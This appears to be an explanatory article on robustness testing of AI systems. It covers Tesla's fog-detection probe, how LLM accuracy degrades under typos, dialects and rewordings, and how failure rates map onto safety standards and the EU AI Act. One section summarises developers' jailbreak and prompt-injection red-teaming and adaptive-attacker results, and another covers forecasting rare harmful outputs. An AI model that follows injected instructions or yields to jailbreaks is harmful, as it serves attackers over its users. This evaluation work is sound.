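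The investigation focuses on this detection software, which NHTSA says may fail to recognise poor visibility and warn the driver appropriately. Corruption accuracy doesn't measure this. A system with poor accuracy in fog that hands over to the driver in good time could be safer than a slightly more accurate one that gives no warning.

Testing the warnings means counting missed warnings and false alarms, and measuring how much time the driver gets to react. NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter to Tesla dated 2 July, asks for all three. Even when the software detects fog correctly, the warning is useless if the driver doesn't notice it. The letter also asks why a 2024 update changed one visibility alert from red to yellow and removed its chime.

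More sensitive software would probably also cause more false alarms. In the letter, NHTSA asks Tesla about the trade-offs of updates that reduced unnecessary braking in poor visibility. The agency had also been investigating 695,000 Teslas for unexpected braking since 2022. It closed that case on the same day as the letter because the demonstrated hazard was low, according to Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026).

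Tesla has updated its visibility software since the fatal crash. Tesla's own analysis found that the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it. NHTSA still has concerns about the updated version, and in March 2026 it moved the case to a more detailed stage called an engineering analysis. NHTSA's opening document covers about 3.2 million vehicles and lists six more incidents that may be related. If the agency finds a safety defect and Tesla doesn't issue a recall, the agency can consider forcing one, according to E&E News' *NHTSA expands probe of Tesla's 'full self-driving' mode*. As of 5 December 2026, there was no sign of a recall or of the case being closed.

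### Nine crashes in how many miles?

Nine crashes show that the failure happens on real roads, but they don't show how often it happens. The rate would be about one crash per million miles if FSD had driven 10 million miles in glare, fog and dust, and a hundred times lower if it had driven a billion. To judge whether FSD is more dangerous than a human driver, investigators would also need the human crash rate in the same conditions.

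In its letter, NHTSA asks Tesla for the monthly mileage of its vehicles in each driving mode, with a reply due by 12 August 2026. The mileage would help, but NHTSA doesn't ask Tesla to separate it by visibility, so the reply alone wouldn't be enough to calculate a crash rate in fog or glare.

The number of crashes is uncertain too. Tesla told NHTSA that limitations in its data had prevented it from identifying all crashes uniformly, and the agency believes some may therefore be missing. But the letter's count also includes any crash in poor visibility if FSD was on at any point in the 15 seconds before impact. Some of these crashes may have had other causes, including mistakes by a driver who had just taken over.

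Other recent reports have similar limits. Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, found three more fatal US crashes in which a Tesla driver-assistance system was reportedly on, and they question how much the public can learn from redacted federal records. In September 2026, NHTSA opened an investigation into comma.ai's driver-assistance software, openpilot, after five crashes into stopped vehicles killed three people and injured 11 others (Lambert, 2026, *NHTSA investigates comma.ai's openpilot over 5 crashes that killed 3*). Good results in tests with simulated fog or attacks wouldn't show that a system can handle stopped vehicles, which are a normal part of traffic.

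Crash records are most useful to testers as a source of conditions to reproduce, such as low sun or a dust cloud with a vehicle ahead. They are much less useful for ruling out attacks, because if a sticker kept a car from detecting a stop sign and nobody noticed the sticker, the crash would probably be recorded as an ordinary accident.

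## How do the two kinds of test apply to language models?

Both kinds of test work on language models, but testers have to adapt them. A language model reads a text, called the prompt, and writes a reply one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. Typing errors, rewordings and dialects affect the model somewhat as noise and fog affect a camera, and an attacker can search for a harmful prompt much as they would search for a harmful image.

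The norm ball fits text badly. A colour value can move by one level out of 255 without changing what a photograph shows, but text has no step that small. Changing one letter can turn "now" into "not", while a paraphrase can replace nearly every word and keep the meaning. Testers therefore have to check whether an altered question still asks the same thing. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) counts a change as harmless if the correct answer stays the same and the question keeps the information needed to reach it. A language model checked samples of the altered questions, and three people also checked the riskiest kinds. In 99.8% of cases, no crucial information was missing.

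A language model's replies also vary by chance. An ordinary image classifier always gives the same image the same label, but a language model usually picks each token at random, according to probabilities it has computed, so it can answer the same prompt correctly once and incorrectly the next time. Testers can remove the randomness by always taking the most probable token, which makes results repeatable but hides failures that users would occasionally see.

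The failure may also be a harmful answer instead of a wrong one, and deciding what is harmful takes judgement too. In its safety report on GPT-5.5, OpenAI traced a low score on hateful content to a marking error, in which translations of offensive text were counted as failures even though its policies allow them.

### Typing errors and stray characters

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*, added typing errors to four question sets, ranging from reading comprehension to mathematical word problems. In the main test, one word in ten had an error, either a neighbouring-key typo or two swapped letters. The figures are accuracies in per cent, averaged over the four sets.

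| Model | Clean | Neighbouring key | Swapped letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, no reasoning | 90.8 | 81.5 | 85.8 |
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning | 90.5 | 75.8 | 81.8 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 86.9 | 73.2 | 70.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 69.6 | 55.0 | 53.9 |

Fillers such as "um" barely lowered scores. Scores fell most on word problems, where swapping letters in only one word in 20 lowered the average for four small models from 69% to 55%. Many of these failures involved numbers, which makes the result harder to interpret, because a typing error in a number can change the right answer. If the question's author meant 48 but typed 84, a model that works with 84 has read the question correctly.

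Zhu and colleagues argue that typos lower accuracy because misspelt words break into unusual tokens, which then get too much weight in the model's calculations. To rule out prompt length as the cause, they padded clean questions with neutral words. Llama 3.1 8B got 66.2% of padded word problems right, 64.2% with wrong keys and 68.2% with swapped letters, so only wrong keys did worse than padding. Wrong keys and swapped letters lowered the model's score by 5 and 1 points here, but by 18 and 28 points at the same error rate in the main test, so this experiment only weakly supports the explanation. A regression over 4,160 examples supports it better, because right answers were more likely to turn wrong the more the words broke up.

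Reasoning before answering does not reliably reduce the losses. It increased them for GPT-5.4, and Romanou and colleagues found that it reduced the average loss only slightly for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, from 2.8 to 2.4 points.

The Meta study covers a wider range of changes. The next table gives the loss in percentage points under the most harmful change in each group, averaged over six multiple-choice tests.

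| Model | Typing and spacing | Padding with symbols | Added context | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen3 32B | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

As with image corruptions, a good result on one kind of change is weak evidence that a model will handle another. Paraphrasing the questions did not lower Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy, but adding quotation marks, spaces or blank lines around the prompt cut it by more than a fifth. The paraphrases may have been too easy, because a language model wrote them and may have tidied up the questions. A single change altered the ranking of six open models in 63% of cases, though that figure includes cases where only two neighbouring models swapped places.

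### Hints, formality and dialect

People also phrase the same request in different ways. In *Lost in the Request*, Chen, Dutt and colleagues (2026) tested email assistants built on GPT-5.6 Terra, an OpenAI model. One benchmark asks for facts from an email archive, and the other two require actions such as sending a message. A language model rewrote each request in several styles, and software applied the grammar of four varieties of English. Automatic checks ensured that every number stayed the same, and a judge model rejected any version that changed what was requested. These are the changes in each benchmark's own score, in points.

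| Request | EnronQA (facts) | ToolTalk (actions) | WorkBench (actions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original score | 92.8 | 52.7 | 90.7 |
| Indirect | −3.2 | −22.4 | −10.7 |
| Formal | −1.0 | −13.9 | −12.2 |
| Casual | −1.0 | −4.0 | −0.4 |
| Indian English | −3.9 | −14.7 | −1.9 |
| Nigerian English | −2.7 | −6.8 | −0.4 |

An indirect request is a hint, such as "Dana doesn't seem to have the new schedule" instead of "Send Dana the new schedule". Indirect and formal requests mainly made the assistants leave out required actions rather than take wrong ones, so a user could get a fluent reply but find the work unfinished. Two of the researchers checked 120 versions and agreed in every case on whether the meaning had survived. Even so, some users might prefer an assistant that waits for a clear instruction before it sends an email.

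The study makes 42 comparisons (14 styles on three benchmarks) without correcting for their number, so about two would look significant by chance. The losses from indirect and formal requests on ToolTalk are large enough to remain significant after a strict correction. The individual dialect results are less certain, although all four dialects lowered accuracy on EnronQA.

An earlier study, *Analyzing Dialectical Biases in LLMs for Knowledge and Reasoning Benchmarks* (Pan, Choi and colleagues, 2025), used the same kind of software to convert exam questions into six varieties of English. GPT-4o mini's accuracy on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, fell from 71.5% in standard English to 68.7% in Singaporean English. The study's headline figure is much larger, a reduction of up to 20%, because it counts only questions that a model had answered correctly in standard English and ignores those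 that changed from wrong to right. Gemma 2B, a very small model, scored 34.1% in both standard and Singaporean English, yet in Singaporean English it missed 21.6% of the questions it had previously answered correctly. Guessing among four options gives 25%, so many of those correct answers were probably lucky.

*How Robust Are LLMs to Vietnamese Dialects?* (2026) reports a similar average effect, a drop of 2.82% across ten models, all of which were affected. Dialect text generated by software may also be too mild a test. Pan and colleagues cite work in which African American English written by people lowered performance more than the rule-based version did.

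### The worst of eleven wordings

All these figures are averages over many questions. Cao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *On the Worst Prompt Performance of Large Language Models*, looked for the worst wording of each request. They produced ten paraphrases per request, corrected them by hand, and scored a model by how likely a judge was to prefer its answer to GPT-4's. Llama 2 70B scored 29.2% on average across the original wording and its ten paraphrases, 54.9% with the best wording for each request, and 9.4% with the worst. The worst wording was rarely the same for different models, just as the worst image perturbation depends on the classifier.

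These results are for models from 2023 and 2024, but the method is still useful. However, random variation between replies can lower the worst-wording score even when wording makes no difference. A model that answers each question correctly 90% of the time, whatever the wording, would score only 31%, because it would get all eleven versions right on only that share of questions. A tester who samples replies should therefore also run the original prompt eleven times and compare the two minimums.

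"Worst" has two meanings in these studies. Romanou and colleagues pick the one type of change that does the most harm across a whole question set, while Cao and colleagues pick the worst wording for each request separately, which is a much stricter test. The first test resembles adding the same perturbation to every image, and the second resembles the usual robust accuracy. Comparing Claude Opus 4.5's loss of 6.5 points with Llama 2's loss of about 20 therefore can't show how much models have improved.

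Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that much of the reported sensitivity comes from rigid scoring. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) reviews the evidence on the other side, including a study of 6.5 million test instances in which paraphrased instructions changed the ranking of models. Hua and colleagues gave seven models the same questions in 12 formats. When software scored the answer options by their computed probabilities, Gemma 2's accuracy on a set of science questions ranged from 25% to 90%. When a language model read the replies and judged whether they were right, the standard deviation across formats fell from 28 points to half a point. (The paper also gives a range of 17 points for the second method, which is impossible with so small a deviation. A range of 1.7 would fit.)

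That is strong evidence against some of the older results, and rigid scoring may also explain part of the damage from padding in *Brittlebench*, but it doesn't explain everything. When people checked a sample of Hua and colleagues' answers, they found that only 73% of questions had the same result, right or wrong, in all 12 formats. On the hardest science set, the figure was 52%. The models always took the most probable token, so randomness can't account for these differences. The average stayed level because gains on some questions offset losses on others, which doesn't help a user who asks one question in one format.

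Romanou and colleagues measure this instability by splitting the variation in a model's results into two parts. If a model answers question i correctly under a share pᵢ of the prompt versions, then

total variance = variance of pᵢ across questions + average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ).

The brittleness score is the second part divided by the total. It is roughly half for most of the open models and more than a quarter for the commercial ones. These are upper limits on the effect of wording, because the researchers ran each version once and couldn't separate that effect from chance.

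The score should also be reported with accuracy. A model that gets every question right under 95% of versions has a brittleness of 100%, because no question is harder than another. Most users would still prefer it to a model that always gets the same half of the questions right and the rest wrong, which has a brittleness of zero.

### What developers report about attacks

In September 2026, both OpenAI and Anthropic published system cards, which are safety reports that accompany new models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) keeps several kinds of result apart:

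- Difficult conversations based on real use, chosen because earlier models had handled them poorly. OpenAI warns that the error rates don't represent average traffic.
- Legitimate requests on sensitive topics, to measure unnecessary refusals.
- A fixed set of jailbreaks, which are prompts written to obtain harmful help that developers have trained the model to refuse.
- Attackers that read the model's replies and adapt over several turns.
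- Prompt injections, which are malicious instructions placed in material that the model reads while working for someone else.

The results for harmful and harmless requests have to be read together, because a model that refused everything would pass every jailbreak test but be useless.

The fixed set has the same weakness as ImageNet-A, a set of photographs chosen because a ResNet-50 got them wrong. Other models wrote the prompts to defeat earlier GPT models, so the earlier models' low scores partly reflect how OpenAI made the test. The adaptive test is more informative about new attacks. OpenAI says its attackers were quite different from those used in training, and it reports a worst-case score for a given number of attempts, where the model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them.

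The prompt-injection result is an average. OpenAI reports that the share of attacks hidden in outside material that the model resisted rose from 96.23% to 99.79%. If each attempt independently had the remaining 0.21% chance of success, an attacker would succeed at least once in 19% of campaigns of 100 attempts and in 88% of campaigns of 1,000. Real attempts are not independent, and some attacks are much better than others, so the true figures could be higher or lower.

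OpenAI concludes that Astra is its most robust frontier model to date. OpenAI tested jailbreaks on the model alone, without the classifiers that add protection in its products, so the results probably understate how hard the whole system is to attack. To learn about ordinary use, OpenAI estimated rates of disallowed content for GPT-5.5 on a sample resembling real user traffic. In the GPT-5.6 card, it forecasts changes in those rates by simulating deployment.

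Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) covers Claude Mythos 5.1 and Claude Fable 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards. Mythos 5.1's safety results varied by test, which a single score would have hidden. It rarely refused harmless requests, but it gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models. It did about as well as its predecessor in longer conversations, and it was Anthropic's most robust model so far on an outside prompt-injection benchmark.

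Anthropic had found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak for Fable 5.1. The model's stronger safeguards also block some harmless work. Anthropic wrote that breaking the previous version's cybersecurity safeguards was "extremely difficult (though not impossible)". Such conclusions, like robust accuracy under attack, depend on how hard the testers tried.

### Forecasting failures too rare to test for

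Widely used models receive billions of prompts a day, while a safety test may contain a thousand. If none of the thousand causes a failure, the failure rate could still be as high as about 0.3% by the 3/n rule, which would mean millions of failures a day.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, get more from the same prompts by using the randomness of the replies. A prompt that produced a safe answer in the test may still have a one-in-a-thousand chance of producing a harmful one. They call this chance the elicitation probability, p, and forecast its highest values in five steps:

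1. Draw a sample of test prompts, for example 1,000, from the same source as the prompts expected in use.
2. Estimate p for each prompt, either by sampling many replies or from the probabilities that the model computes for a particular harmful text.
3. Convert each p to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises.
4. Take the ten highest scores and fit the straight line ln S = aψ + b, where S is the share of prompts that score at least ψ.
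5. Extend the line to S = 1/n, where n is the number of prompts expected in use, and convert the score there back into a probability.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, which describes the largest values in big samples. Under fairly general conditions, these values follow one of three distributions, and the method assumes the Gumbel distribution.

Suppose the top prompt in 100 has a p of 0.03% and the top one in 1,000 has a p of 1.8%. Then −ln p has halved, from 8 to 4. If it halves again with each tenfold increase, the top prompt in 10,000 will have a p of 13.5%, and the top one in 100,000 will have a p of 37%. The forecast is therefore that a prompt in use will work more than a third of the time, even though no prompt in the test worked as often as one time in 50.

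Jones and colleagues tested the method on 2024 versions of Claude, using samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest p among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, compared with 2.4 orders for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. If the 72% and the 1.7 average cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average.

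The method tends to overestimate risk, which is the safer error. It underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the simpler method. Most of these tests measured the probability of one particular harmful text. A smaller experiment sampled whole replies and looked for useful harmful content. In that experiment, the method correctly predicted 75% of the time whether the highest p would exceed one half.

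Harm can come from many low-risk prompts as well as from the single riskiest one. A million prompts that each have a one-in-a-million chance of causing harm have a 63% chance of causing at least one failure. Jones and colleagues also forecast this combined risk from samples of 1,000, with an average error of 1.3 orders of magnitude.

The forecasts assume that prompts in deployment come from the same source as the test prompts. They don't cover attackers who adapt to the model or users who find new uses for it, and the study tested them only up to a thousandfold increase in prompts. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, studied failures in small models that are too rare to find by random sampling. Searching for inputs that produce the rare output, then correcting for the search, gave better estimates than extrapolating from the model's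 internal signals, and both methods did better than random sampling.

### What carries over from image classifiers

Vision models that also process language are still vulnerable to small image changes. In *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models*, Fox, Buchanan and Papadopoulos (2025) used PGD to alter the images given to LLaVA-1.5 and Llama 3.2 Vision, two models that answer questions about pictures, and the accuracy of both fell. Llama was less accurate on clean images but lost less accuracy under attack, so clean accuracy was again a poor guide to robustness.

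*RoboDriveVLM* (Liao, Qi and colleagues, 2025) corrupted both the sensor data and the text instructions given to models that plan a car's path. Models that use language handled most of the sensor corruptions better than other models did, though still not well enough, and they were highly vulnerable to corrupted instructions. A test that only simulates weather, like the driving part of GRAPE-Bench, would miss the vulnerability to corrupted instructions.

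These models sometimes write a path that the car can't use, and the usual error measures skip such cases. Liao and colleagues instead multiply the error by one plus the share of unusable answers. This is better than skipping them, but the penalty is mild, since a model that gives no usable path half the time has its error multiplied by only 1.5.

The relation between the two kinds of robustness is much less clear for text than for images. The studies of typing errors and dialect measure wrong answers, while the system cards mostly measure harmful ones, and neither compares the two kinds of robustness across the same models. A developer can't assume that a model that tolerates bad spelling will resist a jailbreak, or that training a model against jailbreaks will help it tolerate bad spelling. The mathematical link for images doesn't carry over directly, because it depends on Gaussian noise,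 which has no direct equivalent in typed text.

It is also uncertain whether adversarial training reduces language models' performance on ordinary inputs as much as it does for image classifiers, which usually lose accuracy on clean inputs. OpenAI used adversarial training against prompt injection for Astra and reports that the model refuses fewer harmless requests than its predecessors. But Astra differs from those models in many other ways. Isolating the effect of adversarial training would require two versions of the same model, one trained with it and one without.

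## What safety claim does each kind of test support?

A robustness test supports a claim only about the conditions tested. Leaving one of those conditions out of the claim makes it stronger without adding evidence. For example, a test showing that a model withstood certain attacks does not establish that it will withstand anyone who might attack it.

### Stating the conditions

*Lost in Vagueness* (Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues, 2025), an analysis of European rules on robustness, separates two parts of any robustness claim: what should stay stable, and against which changes. A threat model defines those changes, and a careful one also specifies the output that the attacker wants to spoil.

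In *On the Adversarial Robustness of Remote Sensing Semantic Change Detection*, Yu, Xu and Ghamisi (2026) attacked models that compare two aerial or satellite images of the same place and label how the land has changed. Their attacker aims for any wrong output and knows the model, its preprocessing, the correct labels and the gradients. The attacker can alter only the image files, not the landscape, and can change each pixel value by at most a fixed amount. In some tests the attacker could alter just one image, either the earlier or the later, and in others it could alter both.

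The results depended on which output was measured and how much access the attacker had. Attacks could badly corrupt the final labels while the map of where something had changed stayed fairly stable, so a robustness claim that was fair for the map could be false for the labels. Attacks designed on one model and tried on another also did much less damage than attacks with full access. Robustness against an outsider who has only a substitute model is therefore little evidence of robustness against someone who has a copy of the real one.

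### Four results and the claims they support

The table uses the kind of figures that the main tests produce. The middle column gives the strongest claim that each result justifies, and the last column gives an overstated claim that people often base on the same result.

| Result | Justified claim | Unsupported claim |
|---|---|---|
| Corruption benchmark | "The model got 73% of these test images right, averaged equally over 15 simulated corruptions at five severities." | "The model will be right 73% of the time in bad conditions." |
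| Failed attack | "With full access and a limit of 8/255, these attacks found no harmful change for 74% of the test images." | "Nobody can fool the model on those images." |
| Certificate | "With 99.9% confidence, no change to this image with an ℓ2 size below 0.58 alters the smoothed classifier's answer." | "The system is secure." |
| Random sampling | "With 95% confidence, fewer than one in a million perturbations from this distribution make the model err on this image." | "The model will fail less than once in a million uses." |

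Extending the corruption result to deployment requires assuming that all 15 corruptions are equally common in use and that the simulated ones are as hard as the real ones. The first assumption is almost never true, and the street-scene results for fog are evidence against the second.

A failed attack is weak evidence of robustness because a better attack may succeed, as happened with the MeanSparse networks. A safety claim based on failed attacks should therefore specify which attacks were tried and how much effort went into them.

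Only the certificate covers changes that nobody has tried. It applies to only one image and one set of changes, and the answer it proves stable may still be wrong. ISO/IEC 24029-2 (ISO, 2023) is an international standard on the formal methods that produce such certificates for neural networks. These methods can end in a proof, a counterexample or no conclusion, and a run with no conclusion doesn't count as a pass.

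The third part of the series, a draft from ISO (2025), covers statistical methods. It describes sampling estimates as "not sound", meaning they give no guarantee, although sampling can test a wide range of inputs and find counterexamples.

### From a model to a system

All four claims are about a model, but Zhao argues that safety is a property of the whole system, which may have backups, fail-safes and human supervision that no test of the model alone can measure. He links worst-case results to security and probabilities to safety. An attacker looks for the worst case, while accidents happen with some frequency that an engineer can compare with an acceptable one.

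To get from a model's error probability to a system's failure rate, the engineer needs an operational profile. Suppose a car's emergency-braking camera faces nine demands out of ten in clear air, where it misses an obstacle once in a million times, and one in ten in fog, where it misses one in 1,000. Its overall failure probability is

0.9 × 0.000001 + 0.1 × 0.001 ≈ 0.0001,

or about one in 10,000. Fog causes 99% of the failures, so making the camera ten times better in clear air would barely change the total.

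The engineer also has to account for redundancy. Suppose the car has a second sensor, and each sensor fails on one demand in 1,000 overall. If they fail independently, both fail on one demand in a million. But suppose both fail only in fog, which is present on one demand in ten. Each then fails on one foggy demand in 100. Even if their failures are independent within fog, both fail on 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.01 of all demands, or one in 100,000, which is ten times the first estimate.

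A security claim needs the same kinds of information in a different form. The operator has to know which inputs an attacker can submit, whether another part of the system would catch the error, and how many successful attacks are tolerable. Two sensors of different designs may help too, if an attack on one transfers poorly to the other. The operator can't learn any of this from a robust accuracy of 74%, which also doesn't mean that 26% of attacks on the system will succeed.

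What failure rate is acceptable is partly a regulatory question. Zhao mentions two principles that regulators use: risk should be as low as reasonably practicable, and a new system should be at least as safe overall as the one it replaces. He considers it an open problem to rigorously translate a model's robustness estimate, with its uncertainty, into a claim about a system.

### Failures per demand

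Zhao distinguishes systems that act on demand from systems that run continuously. A nuclear plant's emergency shutdown system acts on demand, so engineers usually measure its probability of failure per demand. Flight-control software runs continuously, so engineers measure its failures per hour.

IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, sets failure targets at four safety integrity levels. The targets are per demand for functions needed no more than once a year, and per hour for functions in frequent or continuous use.

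| Level | Failures per demand | Dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

The best model on the CIFAR-10 corruption ranking misclassifies about 8% of corrupted images. If each of those errors were a failed demand, the model alone would be in the range for level 1. This comparison is rough because the images are tiny and many errors in a real system would do no harm.

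Under the 3/n rule, testing alone would need about 3,000 demands without a failure to show that a function meets level 3, and the demands would have to match the operational profile. For a continuous function at level 4, it would need 300 million hours without a failure, or about 34,000 years.

Earning the level takes more than meeting the numerical target. The targets apply to the whole safety function, from the sensor to the brake, and the calculation mainly covers random hardware failures. For software, IEC 61508 relies mostly on required development methods, because a software fault produces the same failure whenever the same conditions return. A neural network that misreads a scene will usually misread an identical one too, so its errors are more like software faults than random hardware failures. A separate ISO/IEC series on functional safety and AI was still under development in July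 2026, according to *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a fact sheet from Luxembourg's Portail Qualité.

### One in a million, ten million times a day

A service that has a failure rate of one in a million and is used ten million times a day will fail about ten times a day, and the chance of a day without any failure is about one in 22,000. That rate is acceptable if each failure is a wrong film recommendation, but far too high if each is a wrong drug dose.

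Now suppose one user finds an input that always fails and submits it once a second. If the operator takes six hours to notice and block it, the service fails 21,600 more times, as many as it would by accident in almost six years. The original estimate no longer describes the risk, even if it was accurate for accidental failures.

The estimate assumed independence, meaning that one use failing doesn't affect whether the next one does, and a fixed distribution, meaning that inputs arrive in the same proportions in use as in the test. The repeat user violates both assumptions, because each failure prompts another attempt with the same input, and an input that was very rare in the test becomes common in use.

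Finding a failing input may take no skill. Ordinary users already encounter about ten failures a day, and only one user needs to notice a failure and tell others. If the model's answers vary at random, a repeated input may fail only some of the time, but far more often than once in a million. The operator then needs to know how quickly staff would notice the failures, how many times someone could repeat them before then, and how much harm each would do. The four results in the earlier table don't measure any of these.

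### How the EU AI Act divides the matter

The EU's AI Act applies its main robustness rules to high-risk systems, such as those used in medical devices, hiring and law enforcement. The official text on the European Commission's *Article 15* page treats accidents and attacks separately. Paragraph 4 requires systems to be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its surroundings, and backups and fail-safe plans can help achieve this. Paragraph 5 requires systems to be resilient against unauthorised third parties who exploit their vulnerabilities, and providers must take measures against adversarial examples where appropriate.

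In *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025) match paragraph 4 to research on noise and distribution shift, and paragraph 5 to research on attacks. They think the wording makes the duty slightly stricter for accidents than for attacks, perhaps because a provider has more control over accidents than over attackers. Neither paragraph requires zero failures, since the Act accepts some remaining risk and takes the state of the art into account.

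The repeat user doesn't clearly fall under either paragraph of Article 15. The failure may have begun as an ordinary error, and a paying customer may not count as an unauthorised third party. Nolte and colleagues place jailbreaks, which customers often write, closer to cybersecurity, so paragraph 5 probably fits better. They also point out that the EU's older Cybersecurity Act covers accidental causes as well as deliberate ones, yet a certificate under that Act can count as evidence for the cybersecurity part of Article 15.

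Nolte and colleagues, like Zhao, stress that the rules are about systems. They read Article 15 as requiring a separate assessment of each component, including the model, and then an assessment of the whole system. A RobustBench score could be part of these assessments but couldn't replace them.

Tamponi and colleagues criticise Article 15's robustness provisions as vague because they contain no metrics, parameters or acceptable thresholds. They compare two published medical classifiers. One looks for kidney cancer in tissue images, and researchers tested it with six kinds of attack. The other looks for signs of tuberculosis in chest X-rays, and researchers trained it on Chinese patients and tested it on American ones. Both tests are reasonable, and Article 15 gives a provider little help in deciding which one a regulator would expect.

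Some of this vagueness is unavoidable in a general law, because a single threshold for every high-risk system would be arbitrary. Tamponi and colleagues want technical standards to supply the missing detail, with common principles and, under them, specific tests for each field.

### Late standards

Article 15 does not apply yet because the EU postponed the high-risk rules through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026), dated 8 July 2026. The rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in listed areas such as employment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products, according to the European Parliament research service's briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026).

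Missing standards were one reason for the delay. If a provider follows an officially recognised standard, its system is presumed to comply with the matching part of the Act. The European Commission asked for these standards in 2023, but the work missed deadlines in April and August 2025. CEN and CENELEC (2025), the two European bodies responsible, then took exceptional steps to have them ready by the end of 2026. By October 2026, only the standard on quality management had appeared.

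The standard for attacks is much further along in development than the one for accidents. CEN and CENELEC's draft cybersecurity standard, *prEN 18282*, went out for comment in May 2026, with publication planned for January 2027. It has sections on adversarial testing, how much knowledge testers should assume an attacker has, and acceptance criteria. According to its introduction, it does not guarantee protection against all possible attacks.

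The draft defines an adversarial example as an input with a small perturbation. The Act's wording is broader and covers any input designed to cause a mistake. A bag over a stop sign isn't a small perturbation, so it falls outside the draft's definition, but it may fall under the draft's broader category of model evasion.

The original plan was for one standard to cover both accuracy and robustness to accidents. Germany's standards institute, DIN, lists that plan with a start date of May 2025, and lists a separate robustness part of the *AI trustworthiness framework* with a start date of 4 August 2026. Providers may therefore wait longest for detailed guidance on robustness to accidents, which Nolte and colleagues consider the stricter of the two duties.

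### What ISO and NIST ask for

The ISO/IEC 24029 series is the closest thing to a general procedure. Its third part is still a draft, and ISO lists the vote on it as closed. Under the draft, a developer would have to:

- describe where the system will operate and which perturbations it should withstand
- set and justify thresholds before the assessment
- test each perturbation separately where possible, and also in meaningful combinations
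- check each part of the intended domain against its own threshold
- repeat the tests regularly on data from actual use

Setting thresholds in advance matters because a developer who chose them after testing could make any model pass. Nolte and colleagues raise a similar concern about metrics, since a model can look more robust under one measure of accuracy than under another.

The draft sets out a procedure, which partly addresses the complaint about vagueness, but the developer still chooses the thresholds. A poor system can also easily meet some of its criteria. One counts a system as robust if its performance drops by less than the threshold, so a classifier that is equally bad with and without corruption would pass. Another measures the error rate under attack at a fixed maximum perturbation, but its list of suitable attacks includes the fast gradient sign method, which is too weak to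 use alone.

In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has a voluntary AI Risk Management Framework. The 2023 version puts robustness under "valid and reliable" and adversarial examples under "secure and resilient", a division much like the AI Act's. NIST recommends that organisations document how far their results generalise beyond the conditions of development, check that the remaining risk is within the tolerance they set themselves, and show that the system can fail safely.

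### Is a worst-case standard too strict?

Zhao thinks worst-case evaluation is often unnecessary, especially for large models that nobody is attacking, because keeping the share of harmful perturbations below an acceptable level is enough. Nolte and colleagues add that complex models can't generally be expected to resist every attack, since nobody can foresee all attacks and attackers adapt to defences.

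The test results support this objection. A rule that allowed no failures within a small norm ball would exclude even the leading models on RobustBench.

A worst-case search can take far less computation than random testing. A PGD search with 20 steps and three random starts takes at most 60 gradient computations per image, while showing that random failures are rarer than one in a million takes three million trials. Making a model pass the search is harder, because adversarial training usually lowers accuracy on unperturbed images.

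The main reply to the objection is that averages can hide harm that falls on a few people. Suppose ten million people each use a face-recognition system once a day to enter their workplace. One version fails at random, once in a million uses. Another always works except for ten people, whom it never recognises. Both fail ten times a day on average, but the first gives each person only about a 0.04% chance of any failure in a year, while the second locks out the same ten people every day.

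The rules partly address this. Nolte and colleagues note that providers must document accuracy separately for the people or groups a system is meant for, and the ISO draft requires each part of the domain to meet its own threshold. Both measures work only if someone has identified the right groups beforehand. If the ten people all live in a region with a million users, that region's failure rate is one in 100,000, well within a threshold of one in 1,000. Searching for failures can reveal a group that nobody thought to list, so it is useful even where no developer could achieve zero failures.
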